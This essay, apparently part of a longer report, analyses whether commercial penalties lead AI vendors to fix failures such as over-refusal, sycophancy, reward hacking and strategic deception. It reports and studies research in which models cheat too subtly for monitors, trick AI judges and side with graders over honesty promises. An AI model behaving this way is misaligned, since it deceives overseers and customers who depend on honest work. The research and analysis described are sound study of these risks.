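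| Failure | Frequency | Visibility | Delay | Attributability to the vendor | Who bears the harm | Do users mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | About 2% to 33% of answers, depending on the test (B) | High in court, low where nobody checks (B) | Seconds to years (B) | Low if a deployer stands in between (B) | Users, deployers and their customers (B) | Yes, once they notice (B) |
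| Over-refusal | Under 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch (A) | Near 1 (B) | Seconds (B) | Near 1 in the vendor's own app (C) | The user (B) | Yes (A) |
| Sycophancy | 9% of personal-advice conversations with Claude (A) | Low unless extreme (B) | Days if extreme (A), otherwise unknown | Near 1 in the vendor's own app, once noticed (C) | Users and people close to them (B) | Many prefer it (A) |
| Reward hacking | 0.8% to 62.8% of test runs, depending on the model (B) | Unknown in customers' work | Minutes to months (C) | Falls as records disappear (C) | The customer and people who use its software (C) | Yes, once they notice (B) |
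| Misuse uplift | Unknown | Low (B) | Unknown | Low; records name no organization in 45% of misuse incidents (A) | Mostly people outside the sale (B) | No, the user gains (C) |
| Strategic deception | Unknown in use; covert actions in 0.3% to 13% of tests (B) | Unknown, lower for skilled deceivers (C) | Unknown | Unknown | Users, vendors and outsiders (C) | Yes, if they find out (C) |

Only six entries have an A, and five of those concern over-refusal and sycophancy, which vendors can count in their own apps. Even these figures are rough. Anthropic's 5%, for example, includes some justified blocks. Entries marked "Unknown" could still be large, and they appear most often for misuse and strategic deception, which could do the most damage.

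### Three failures in the penalty formula

The penalty formula, N × f × v × a × l × exp(−rL), converts ratings like these into a penalty in money. The inputs below are invented but roughly follow the ratings. Customers use the model 100 million times a month, and the vendor discounts future losses at 30% a year. Each failure that someone notices and traces to the vendor costs it a tenth of the harm. The reward hacking is the subtle kind that passes review, and the misuse is one attack a month that would have failed without the model.

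| | Over-refusal | Reward hacking | Misuse uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per month (N × f) | 500,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Harm per failure | $1 | $50 | $10 million |
| Visibility (v) | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attributability (a) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Vendor's loss per traced failure (l) | $0.10 | $5 | $1 million |
| Delay (L) | none | 8 months | 3 years |
| **Monthly penalty** | **$42,750** | **$24,600** | **$8,100** |
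| Monthly harm | $500,000 | $5 million | $10 million |
| Penalty as a share of harm | 8.6% | 0.49% | 0.08% |

For each dollar of harm a failure causes, the vendor loses 8.6 cents if the failure is a refusal, about half a cent if it is reward hacking and less than a tenth of a cent if it is misuse. This share measures exposure better than the monthly total, which can be large just because a failure is common.

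Because the measures are multiplied together, one value near zero makes the result small even when the others are high. Suppose the model left out harmless details without telling anyone, so that users noticed only 1% of its needless refusals. The penalty would fall from $42,750 to $450, and perfect attribution would raise it only to $500 because there would be so few complaints to attribute. Averaging the measures would hide this. A visibility of 0.01 and an attributability of 0.9 average about 0.46, which looks moderate, but fewer than one failure in a hundred would be both noticed and traced.

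### Changing each input tenfold

Nobody knows most of these inputs to within a factor of ten, so a useful ranking has to hold despite errors of that size. The next table shows what happens to the ranking by share of harm when one input for one failure is multiplied or divided by ten. Visibility and attributability are capped at 1, and the discount rate changes for all three failures at once.

| Input | Does over-refusal stay on top? | Does reward hacking stay above misuse? |
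|---|---|---|
| Number of failures | Yes | Yes, because harm changes in proportion |
| Visibility | Yes | Not if it falls for reward hacking |
| Attributability | Yes | Not if it falls for reward hacking or rises for misuse |
| Vendor's loss per traced failure | Yes | Not if it falls for reward hacking or rises for misuse |
| Delay | Yes | About level if reward hacking takes nearly seven years to surface |
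| Discount rate | Yes | Yes |

Over-refusal ranks first throughout. Its share of harm is about 105 times that of misuse, so even two tenfold errors in the same direction would leave it slightly larger. The order of reward hacking and misuse is much less certain.

A ranking by monthly penalty changes even more easily. If needless refusals were ten times rarer, their penalty would drop to about $4,300, the lowest of the three. If the attacks were ten times more common, misuse would cost the vendor about $81,000 a month, the most of the three. Ranking the failures by total cost to a vendor therefore requires good frequency figures, and there are none for misuse.

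### How long corrections took

If exposure drives vendors' work, they should correct the most exposed failures soonest. Among corrections whose timing is known, the quickest was to Grok, a chatbot from xAI (later SpaceXAI). On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The company noticed the posts the next morning and disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

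The update had restored old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post that Grok was answering. Grok therefore echoed the extremism in those posts. This resembles sycophancy, except that everyone on X could see the replies.

| Failure | First appeared | Correction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's extremist posts | July 7, 2025 | xAI disabled the chatbot | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o's extreme flattery | April 24–25, 2025 | OpenAI began restoring an older version | 3 to 4 days |
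| Fable 5's biology blocks | June 9, 2026 | Anthropic announced a better classifier | 2 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coding shortcuts | February 2025 | Anthropic released models that took fewer | 3 months |
| Claude 2.1's needless refusals | November 21, 2023 | Anthropic released Claude 3 | 3 to 4 months |

These times only partly fit the ranking. Over-refusal has the highest exposure, yet its corrections took months, while OpenAI started to withdraw the flattering model within days. One reason is that over-refusal is harder to fix. OpenAI and xAI could stop their problems by undoing an update or switching something off, but Anthropic had to train a new model or classifier to reduce refusals without letting dangerous requests through. Anthropic had also chosen to block almost all biology at first, so some of the two months reflects caution.

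The corrections were also partial. OpenAI's older version was still sycophantic, and Fable 5 still blocked questions about virology. Misuse uplift and strategic deception have no comparable dates, because nobody knows when these failures began or whether the vendor has corrected them. The table therefore shows how quickly vendors deal with failures that somebody has noticed, but it cannot be used to test the lower end of the ranking.

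### Grok's sales and its government contracts

Grok's posts were about as visible and traceable as a failure can be. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) complained that the chatbot had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. On July 14, six days after the posts, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, though the Pentagon may have spent far less.

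The timing of the contract makes it weaker evidence. In June, a day after the announcement of OpenAI's award, DefenseScoop reported that more deals with leading AI companies were coming. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (Office of Senator Warren, 2025) cited reports that xAI was a late addition that the Pentagon had not considered before March. If officials had already chosen xAI by July 8, the award shows only that the posts did not make them cancel.

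Another federal buyer, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles government technology contracts, did react to the posts. It backed out of a planned partnership, according to a Wired report cited in The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract*. FedScoop reported that the agency's AI safety team then analyzed Grok 3 and Grok 4 and tried to reproduce the problem.

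The GSA announced a deal with xAI on September 25, about eleven weeks after the posts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025), federal agencies could buy Grok for $0.42 per organization until March 2027. At that price, the delay cost xAI almost nothing in direct sales, though it may have given rivals time to win government users.

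Consumers did not abandon Grok either. ProPakistani's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Hits Wild Revenue Spike with "Waifu" Companion* (2025) cites estimates by the app-data company Appfigures that revenue from Grok's iPhone app, before store fees, rose from $99,000 on July 8 to $419,000 on July 11. Daily installations rose from 52,000 to 197,000. But xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, so the increase mostly reflects demand for the new model, and the figures cannot show how many more people would have bought it without the scandal.

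The growth lasted through the summer. Ariel (2025), in *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer*, estimated that Grok's monthly mobile app revenue, after store fees, rose from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August. Over the same period, Gemini's revenue grew 55%, Claude's grew 40% and ChatGPT's fell 8%. Ariel credited Grok's new features and Musk's promotion of them. Grok still had less than 5% of the market for AI assistants at the end of May 2026, according to 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), a Chinese report of data from Sensor Tower.

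A similar episode followed in January 2026, when people used Grok to make sexualized images of others without their consent. PBS's *Pentagon embraces Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* reports that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to its networks. The victims need not have been customers, and the consequences for the vendor came from governments acting on the victims' behalf.

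Visibility and attributability were close to 1 in both episodes, but the loss per failure depended on the buyer. Someone who pays for Grok to write code may dislike its posts about Hitler but consider them irrelevant to the purchase. The Pentagon wanted models for military work and was also buying from three other vendors, so it did not depend on Grok alone. The GSA had to offer one product to many civilian agencies and was more cautious, at least for a few weeks.

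### Share prices and company filings

Researchers can also use share prices to measure what a failure costs. In an event study, they compare a company's share price after an event with the price they would have expected from movements in the wider market. If the shares fall 3% over three days when they were expected to rise 1%, the difference, called the abnormal return, is −4 percentage points.

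*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, with larger declines at small firms and in more recent years. Inaccuracy did the most damage, followed by problems with safety, privacy and fairness. This order fits the theory reasonably well, since customers often encounter wrong answers themselves, while unfair treatment may fall on people who never chose the product.

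*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found a much larger average abnormal loss, 21.04%, in a much smaller sample of five American firms. A single collapse can dominate an average of so few firms. For example, one fall of 80% and four of about 6% would give roughly the same average. Apparent losses can also lose statistical significance once researchers correct for biases in the method, as has happened in work on cyberattacks.

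Share prices also reflect how surprised investors are. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding by Tianqi Jiang and colleagues that prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. A well-known failure could therefore cost a company a lot without moving its share price on the day it happens, because investors had already allowed for the cost.

Companies' risk disclosures provide a rough check on the ranking. Companies with shares listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings before and after each one. The companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in at least one of those filings for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

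This might have happened simply because companies list more technical risks than social ones. To test that, the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year. Companies would have disclosed 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms in advance by chance, but they actually disclosed 62% and 1%. So companies seem to warn investors least about harms for which nobody in particular can demand payment.

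Fraud fits the ranking less well, because misuse is near the bottom but companies disclosed the relevant risk for 58% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation. They may have done so because fraud can bring lawsuits and fines even when the victims are not customers. Companies can also disclose a risk without measuring its cost, and many of the warnings were general statements about AI. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

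All this evidence is weakest for AI developers, the companies that matter most here. Event studies can cover only companies with a share price, and many of the companies they cover use AI without developing it. The filings that Allmendinger and colleagues examined did not cover private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, although the records linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

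### What a single rating misses

One vivid event can cost a vendor more than a million minor ones. If each noticed and traced refusal cost a vendor ten cents, 50 million of them would cost $5 million. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the driverless-car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after one accident in October 2023. They observe that such changes followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

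Press coverage also distorts the evidence, because dramatic failures are more likely to enter incident databases. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cautions that its figures from one such database do not represent all harm from AI. Fines and settlements don't capture all of the harm either. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) describes an airline that lost a negligible amount of money over an AI incident but considerable public trust. If that is right, the payment greatly understates the airline's loss, though the vendor may have neither paid nor lost trust.

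The measures are also correlated, because a dramatic failure is easier both to notice and to trace. Suppose half of a vendor's failures are dramatic, with a visibility and an attributability of 0.9, and the other half are obscure, with 0.1 for each. Then 81% of the dramatic failures and 1% of the obscure ones are noticed and traced to the vendor, or 41% overall. Multiplying the average visibility by the average attributability, both 0.5, gives only 25%. This understates the penalty and doesn't show that nearly all of it comes from the dramatic failures.

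The ratings also depend on how a product is used. Software that checks every reference could make invented citations in scientific papers as visible as those in court filings, without any change in the model. Complete logs of a company's coding agents could make their old shortcuts easier to trace. Anyone who uses the table to compare products should therefore rate the failures again for their own use.

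### What insurers will and will not cover

Insurers need much the same information that the formula uses. To set a premium for AI losses, an insurer has to estimate how many failures will lead to claims and what each claim will cost, and establish whose policy should pay. Delay is a further problem, because a claim may arrive years after the insurer set the premium.

Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional clauses from the ISO unit of Verisk, which writes standard policy wording. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, arising from generative AI. Another removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury. The third removes cover for bodily injury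 and property damage under the part of a policy that covers a company's products and completed work.

These clauses took effect in January 2026 and could apply broadly. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, they define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including code. This definition covers every chatbot and coding agent in the six cases.

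The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with an exclusion it calls "absolute", for policies covering professional errors and company directors' decisions. Insurance Journal reports that the exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to identify content that someone else produced with AI. A company that relied on a consultant's report without spotting its AI-invented figures might have no cover, even if the company never used AI itself.

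Older policies may still pay for AI failures because they don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) gives the example of a logistics platform that fails and disrupts a supply chain, a loss that cyber or property insurance might cover. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers are now writing exclusions for AI into their contracts.

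Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's clauses, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. He said AI would create exposures "that were never contemplated before", and that without exclusions some insurers might refuse to cover a customer at all. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but noted that broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell. She thought some insurers would instead cover AI for a higher premium. The startup Armilla has already introduced AI cover in partnership with Lloyd's, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*.

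Past lawsuits give insurers little help in pricing the six failures. AI-related lawsuits rose 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and personal injury claims, mainly over privacy and personal data, 10.2%. McMullin also listed discrimination, consumer protection and shareholder disputes as common subjects. An insurer could use such records to price a copyright claim, but they contain much less about a coding agent that special-cases a tax function.

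Shared models could make the risk harder to insure even if the average loss were known. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, or $1 million, and will almost never face more than twenty. Now suppose all the companies use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update harms them all. The average is still $1 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $100 million in a bad one. The premium would have to cover the cost of keeping that much money available.

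If an insurance policy excludes AI losses, the deployer bears them and has more reason to demand a reliable model or a refund from the vendor, but only for losses it can detect. A policy that covered AI would have the same limitation, because a company cannot claim for a deception it has not discovered. To price that risk, an insurer would need audits as well as records of past claims.

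## Whether fixing what users notice also fixes what they do not

Customers ask vendors for fewer invented facts and for code that works. If the methods that meet those demands also made models more honest where nobody checks, market feedback would reach more failures than the ratings suggest. Some writers expect this. Others expect the benefit to be limited to work that is easy to check, or think fixing visible failures makes hidden ones more dangerous.

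### Safety as a selling point

Belfield (2023), in *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe*, made the optimistic case that AI companies should invest heavily in safety for their own commercial good. Belfield then worked at a Cambridge University center that studies existential risk. The article appeared in the month that OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before the launch and reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. ChatGPT had grown to more than 100 million users without OpenAI having to take it down. By contrast, Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days in 2022 because it invented academic papers, and Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after its 2016 release because it made racist statements.

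The examples support that conclusion for failures the public can see. They could hardly include a company that lost sales over a fault nobody noticed. Even for visible failures, the lesson did not last, since the update behind Grok's extremist posts in 2025 was live for 16 hours, as long as Tay had been.

The argument covers hidden failures only if the methods that fix visible failures also fix hidden ones. One method Belfield recommended was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's rankings of a model's answers. If they cannot tell an honest answer from a convincing false one, their rankings will not directly favor honesty. Models could still become more honest if learning to be honest where people can check makes them honest elsewhere too.

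### Good habits that carried over

OpenAI researchers found evidence of such habits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, wrote realistic conversations that tempt a model to behave badly, for example by overstating a scientific conclusion or resisting a correction. They mixed a small amount of these conversations into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of training but none of the conversations. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests not used in its training, including tests of deception and reward hacking.

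In another version, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health. When the researchers instead left out conversations about health and science, the model improved on health. OpenAI already trains its models on health data to serve hundreds of millions of users. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that models trained on a lot of such data do especially well on tests of alignment, meaning how far a model does what its developers intend. A vendor that improved its medical answers to please customers might therefore also make its coding agent more honest.

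But the researchers chose the traits deliberately. A training set built from customer complaints would contain few examples of faults that customers missed, and feedback can reward the wrong thing, as the thumbs-up button did with GPT-4o's flattery. The count of 44 also doesn't show how large the improvements were. And every test relies on some way of recognizing bad behavior, so a model might also have scored higher because it had become better at looking good to graders.

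Bad behavior also seems to carry over from one task to another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 experiments by MacDiarmid and other researchers at Anthropic, in which training that rewarded open cheating made models misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. If cheating on coding tests can lead to other misconduct, a vendor that stops it because programmers complain may also prevent hidden failures. This is probably the best argument that fixing visible failures also fixes hidden ones, because here the visible fault helps cause the hidden one.

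How the vendor stops the spread matters, though. In inoculation prompting, the vendor tells the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable in this exercise, so taking it no longer goes against the model's instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can leave undesirable habits behind. It also targets what the model learns from cheating and does not necessarily stop the cheating itself, so customers' complaints about cheating would be a poor guide to whether it had worked.

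### Work that is expensive to check

The Redwood Research writer who described unflagged shortcuts in coding expects cheating and overselling that are easy to notice and measure to decrease fairly quickly, because such behavior gets in the way of many commercial uses. But the writer doubts that commercial incentives alone will fix the forms that are hard to measure. In the writer's experience, models are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work.

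Much of safety research consists of conceptual questions that experts disagree about and no test can settle. The same misbehavior slows both this work and research on making models more capable, but the Redwood writer thinks it probably already does slightly more damage to safety research. If the middle position is right, the gap should widen once vendors have fixed the parts that matter most to customers. Models would then speed up the development of more powerful AI while remaining unreliable helpers in making it safe. The writer also expects that people will at some point hand most safety work over to AI, and will have to do so quickly.

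How much safety research would gain depends on what vendors do about work that is hard to check. They could pay experts to grade it. Suppose 2,000 carefully graded examples cost $1 million. A vendor can easily recover that from a legal product that earns $50 million a year, but not from 300 safety researchers who each pay $200 a month, or $720,000 a year in total. If the vendor paid only for grading legal work, safety research would benefit only if the careful habits a model learned on contracts carried over to it, and legal customers have no reason to find out whether they do.

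Vendors could also train on results, for example by checking a year later whether a model's sales forecast was right. That works for a forecast, but someone who asks a model whether a plan for controlling future AI is sound cannot wait to see if the plan fails. An easier option is to have other models grade the work, which is possible in any field, including safety research. In the Redwood writer's projects, though, AI reviewers often believed misleading write-ups, so this kind of training could reward a convincing write-up more than good work.

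All of this would leave safety researchers better off than if vendors did nothing. But they might see the models improve in areas they could check, and then trust them too much in areas they couldn't.

### Problems that leaders can see

In November 2025, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that progress on visible problems can do harm even if it has no bad effect on the models. Dai called a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while they can see a serious problem, but an illegible problem will not stop them. Solving legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the rest.

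In an invented example, researchers will need three years to solve the last legible problem and five to solve an illegible one. If leaders release the AI as soon as the legible problem is solved, the world lives with the illegible problem for two years. If extra funding solves the legible problem a year sooner, the release also comes a year sooner, and the dangerous period grows to three years.

The result depends on leaders being willing to wait. If competition forces a release after two years regardless, the extra funding means that the AI comes out with one unsolved problem instead of two. Several people who replied to Dai raised this objection, saying that companies seem to release new models whether or not known problems remain, and that even clear evidence of a serious risk might not overcome competitive pressure.

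Vendors' behavior so far fits both accounts. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet knowing that it special-cased tests, and OpenAI released its flattering update although some testers thought it felt off. But Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview over hacking, a risk that any executive can understand, and launched a public model of the same class once it had filters for dangerous requests. This is close to the pattern Dai described. The filters dealt with a legible problem and made the launch possible, but they were not designed to detect whether the model was deceiving anyone. Leaders may delay releases only for the problems they fear most.

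Dai attributed a more hopeful view of legible problems to Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF. On this view, some legible problems have to be worked on first, because researchers cannot learn to align models that are too capable for people to supervise until they have some skill at aligning present ones. Some safety researchers who worked on human feedback did not think it would be enough on its own, but wanted it to work well so that they could test other methods. Dai would reply by asking whether some less legible problems would still be safer and more valuable to work on.

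Research on cheating, a fault that annoys programmers, helped one team decide where to look for a fault that programmers cannot see. Højmark and colleagues chose coding for their study of a hidden tendency partly because models often cheat there, and because in earlier work they had seen models reason openly about how to pass tests.

RLHF shows how hard it is to add up the effects. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* quotes a critic who argued that controversial statements had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, and that RLHF made them much easier to prevent. If so, safety researchers helped remove an obstacle to selling chatbots. But someone else might have removed it soon afterwards, in which case the researchers sped up the products' release only a little.

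Dai recommended making illegible problems legible, which Dai considered almost as good as solving them. In terms of the four measures, that means raising visibility. An audit that catches a model lying gives its vendor's leaders a reason to wait and customers something to complain about.

### When a penalty teaches concealment

One critic who replied to Dai worried less about early release than about the methods used to fix the problems people notice. The critic said these methods often make illegible problems worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. Whether this is right depends on how the hidden fault is related to the behavior that training rewards.

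Training can spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and that 60% of the confident ones are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. If each round of training copies the model's answers in proportion to how often they are correct, 60% of its answers will sound confident after one round and 77% after three, although no grader ever looked at tone. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, gives the same result. In its simplest form, which assumes that copies keep the trait unchanged,

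change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

Here the covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the share rises by 0.1 in the first round.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this in a small artificial system. It kept the reward the same and varied only the trait's initial frequency and its correlation with good actions. Traits spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. The paper then applied the same analysis to small language models.

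When training penalizes a visible fault, a hidden fault that tends to occur in the same answers will also become less common. Mistakes from careless work probably follow this pattern, since a model that skips its checks makes some that users see and others that they miss. But a hidden fault will become more common if it is a way of avoiding the penalty.

Suppose a model does honest work in 60% of its attempts at a hard task, cheats obviously in 30% and cheats subtly in 10%. Honest work passes half the time and cheating always passes. Training copies attempts in proportion to their reward, and the developer can choose to give obvious cheating no reward.

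| After three rounds of training | Honest | Obvious cheating | Subtle cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 16% | 63% | 21% |
| Obvious cheating earns nothing | 43% | 0% | 57% |

The penalty reduces cheating overall, from 84% of attempts to 57%. But all the remaining cheating is subtle, so customers who could see only obvious cheating would think the problem was solved, even though there is nearly three times as much subtle cheating as there would have been without the penalty.

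*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which models trained against an AI judge learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to notice, or to trick the judge by impersonating it. A monitor that works well at the start of training may miss most of the cheating by the end.

Hu and colleagues let a model learn from the cheats a monitor caught, but confined that learning to a separate set of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior), which they deleted after training. This could remove both the cheats the monitor caught and ones it could not detect, while the model still learned to do the task. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors, but the result counts against the idea that fixing visible faults must make the others harder to detect.

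A vendor might be able to predict whether a fault will become more or less common during reinforcement learning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predictions based on two measurements made before this training begins: how common a behavior already is, and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single run, a related equation predicted how much different parts of the reward would improve across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. The approach also predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different rewards. Someone must still recognize a misbehavior to measure it, so the method would help most with faults that a careful developer can find but customers cannot.

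Commercial pressure can favor concealment in another way. The Redwood writer points out that vendors choose between training methods partly by how well the resulting models behave in use. If a method produced a model that cheated in training, where cheating is rewarded, but behaved well with customers, that method would look better than one whose cheating showed up in the product. Many such models would be harmless in practice, but a strategic deceiver would also fit the description, because it has a reason to score well in training and look trustworthy afterwards. This argument is theoretical, but it is the only one here in which customer satisfaction helps select for the hidden fault.

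### Which side o3 took

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking, a tendency that customers could not detect from ordinary use. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as an automatic test. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), one of the researchers, distinguishes this from reward hacking with the example of a model that could hard-code a test result but does the work properly because it expects a grader to catch the hard-coding. This model is reward-seeking without hacking, and the customer gets good code.

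As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that does what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers had to change what the model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would not have worked well, because capable models may treat such a statement as a test. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

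Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = promises broken when the grader rewards completion − promises broken when it rewards honesty.

The researchers applied this to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of capability training, before any safety training. The gap between the two rates grew from 16 percentage points in an early version (40% and 24%) to 78 points in a late one (87% and 9%). The late version often acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning.

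The pattern also appeared in matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents described conflicts among these other parties, the results changed comparatively little during training, which suggests that the models had not simply become more obedient to documents in general. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

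These experiments do not measure the effect of commercial pressure. OpenAI did not sell the versions of o3 that the researchers tested, and nobody compared training driven by customers' complaints with other training. The market is linked to the results indirectly, because customers pay for models that can do difficult work, vendors use reinforcement learning to produce them, and reward-seeking increased during this run. Safety training might have removed the reward-seeking, or might have taught the models only what safety graders reward.

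In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The developers of Olmo 3 have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning to show the effect, or o3's may have been unusual, but two models are too few to tell.

Theory suggests why the amount and variety of training might matter. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick for getting a high score. A trick that works on one kind is rewarded in 1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be rewarded in all of it. *Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026),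 by Teun van der Weij and six colleagues, proposes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments.

Customers want models that can handle many kinds of work, so the market pushes vendors toward varied training. But honesty is also a habit that can work across many environments if graders reward it. The results of Jagadeesh and colleagues may have the same explanation as those for o3. The mathematics favors general traits over narrow ones but does not determine whether those traits are good or bad.

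### Observations that would settle it

A vendor could test whether fixing the failures users notice also fixes the ones they miss by training two copies of a model, identical except that one gets extra training on customers' complaints. Outside auditors would then check both copies for deception and subtle cheating, using methods the vendor had not used in training. If the copy trained on complaints misbehaved less, and this stayed true as models became more capable, that would be good evidence that the fixes carry over. If it misbehaved more, that would support the claim that such training encourages concealment.

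The test would have to look at more than behavior, since a reward-seeking model may behave well whenever it suspects an audit. Anthropic has begun to examine activity inside its models. Højmark and colleagues cite its finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that the model was taking a grader into account, although neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning about graders grew during training. Both models went on sale, so the tendency is not confined to unreleased versions of o3. If these internal signs became rarer as customers' complaints fell, that would suggest that fixing what users notice also fixes what they do not. An increase would suggest the opposite, though reasoning about a grader is not in itself harmful.

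To test the middle position, experts could grade software, market analyses and safety research by successive models, with no time limit and without knowing which model had produced each piece. The Redwood writer would expect the software to improve sooner than the other two. Gray Swan's cheating rates cannot distinguish this view from full transfer, because they cover only cheating that a tester could define and count.

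Testing Dai's argument requires evidence about launch dates rather than about the models themselves. Vendors' internal records would show whether a launch had been waiting for a particular safety problem to be solved, how soon after the solution the launch came, and which other problems staff still considered open. If launches kept to the same schedule however many known problems remained, solving the legible ones would not bring launches forward, and the case against working on them would largely disappear.
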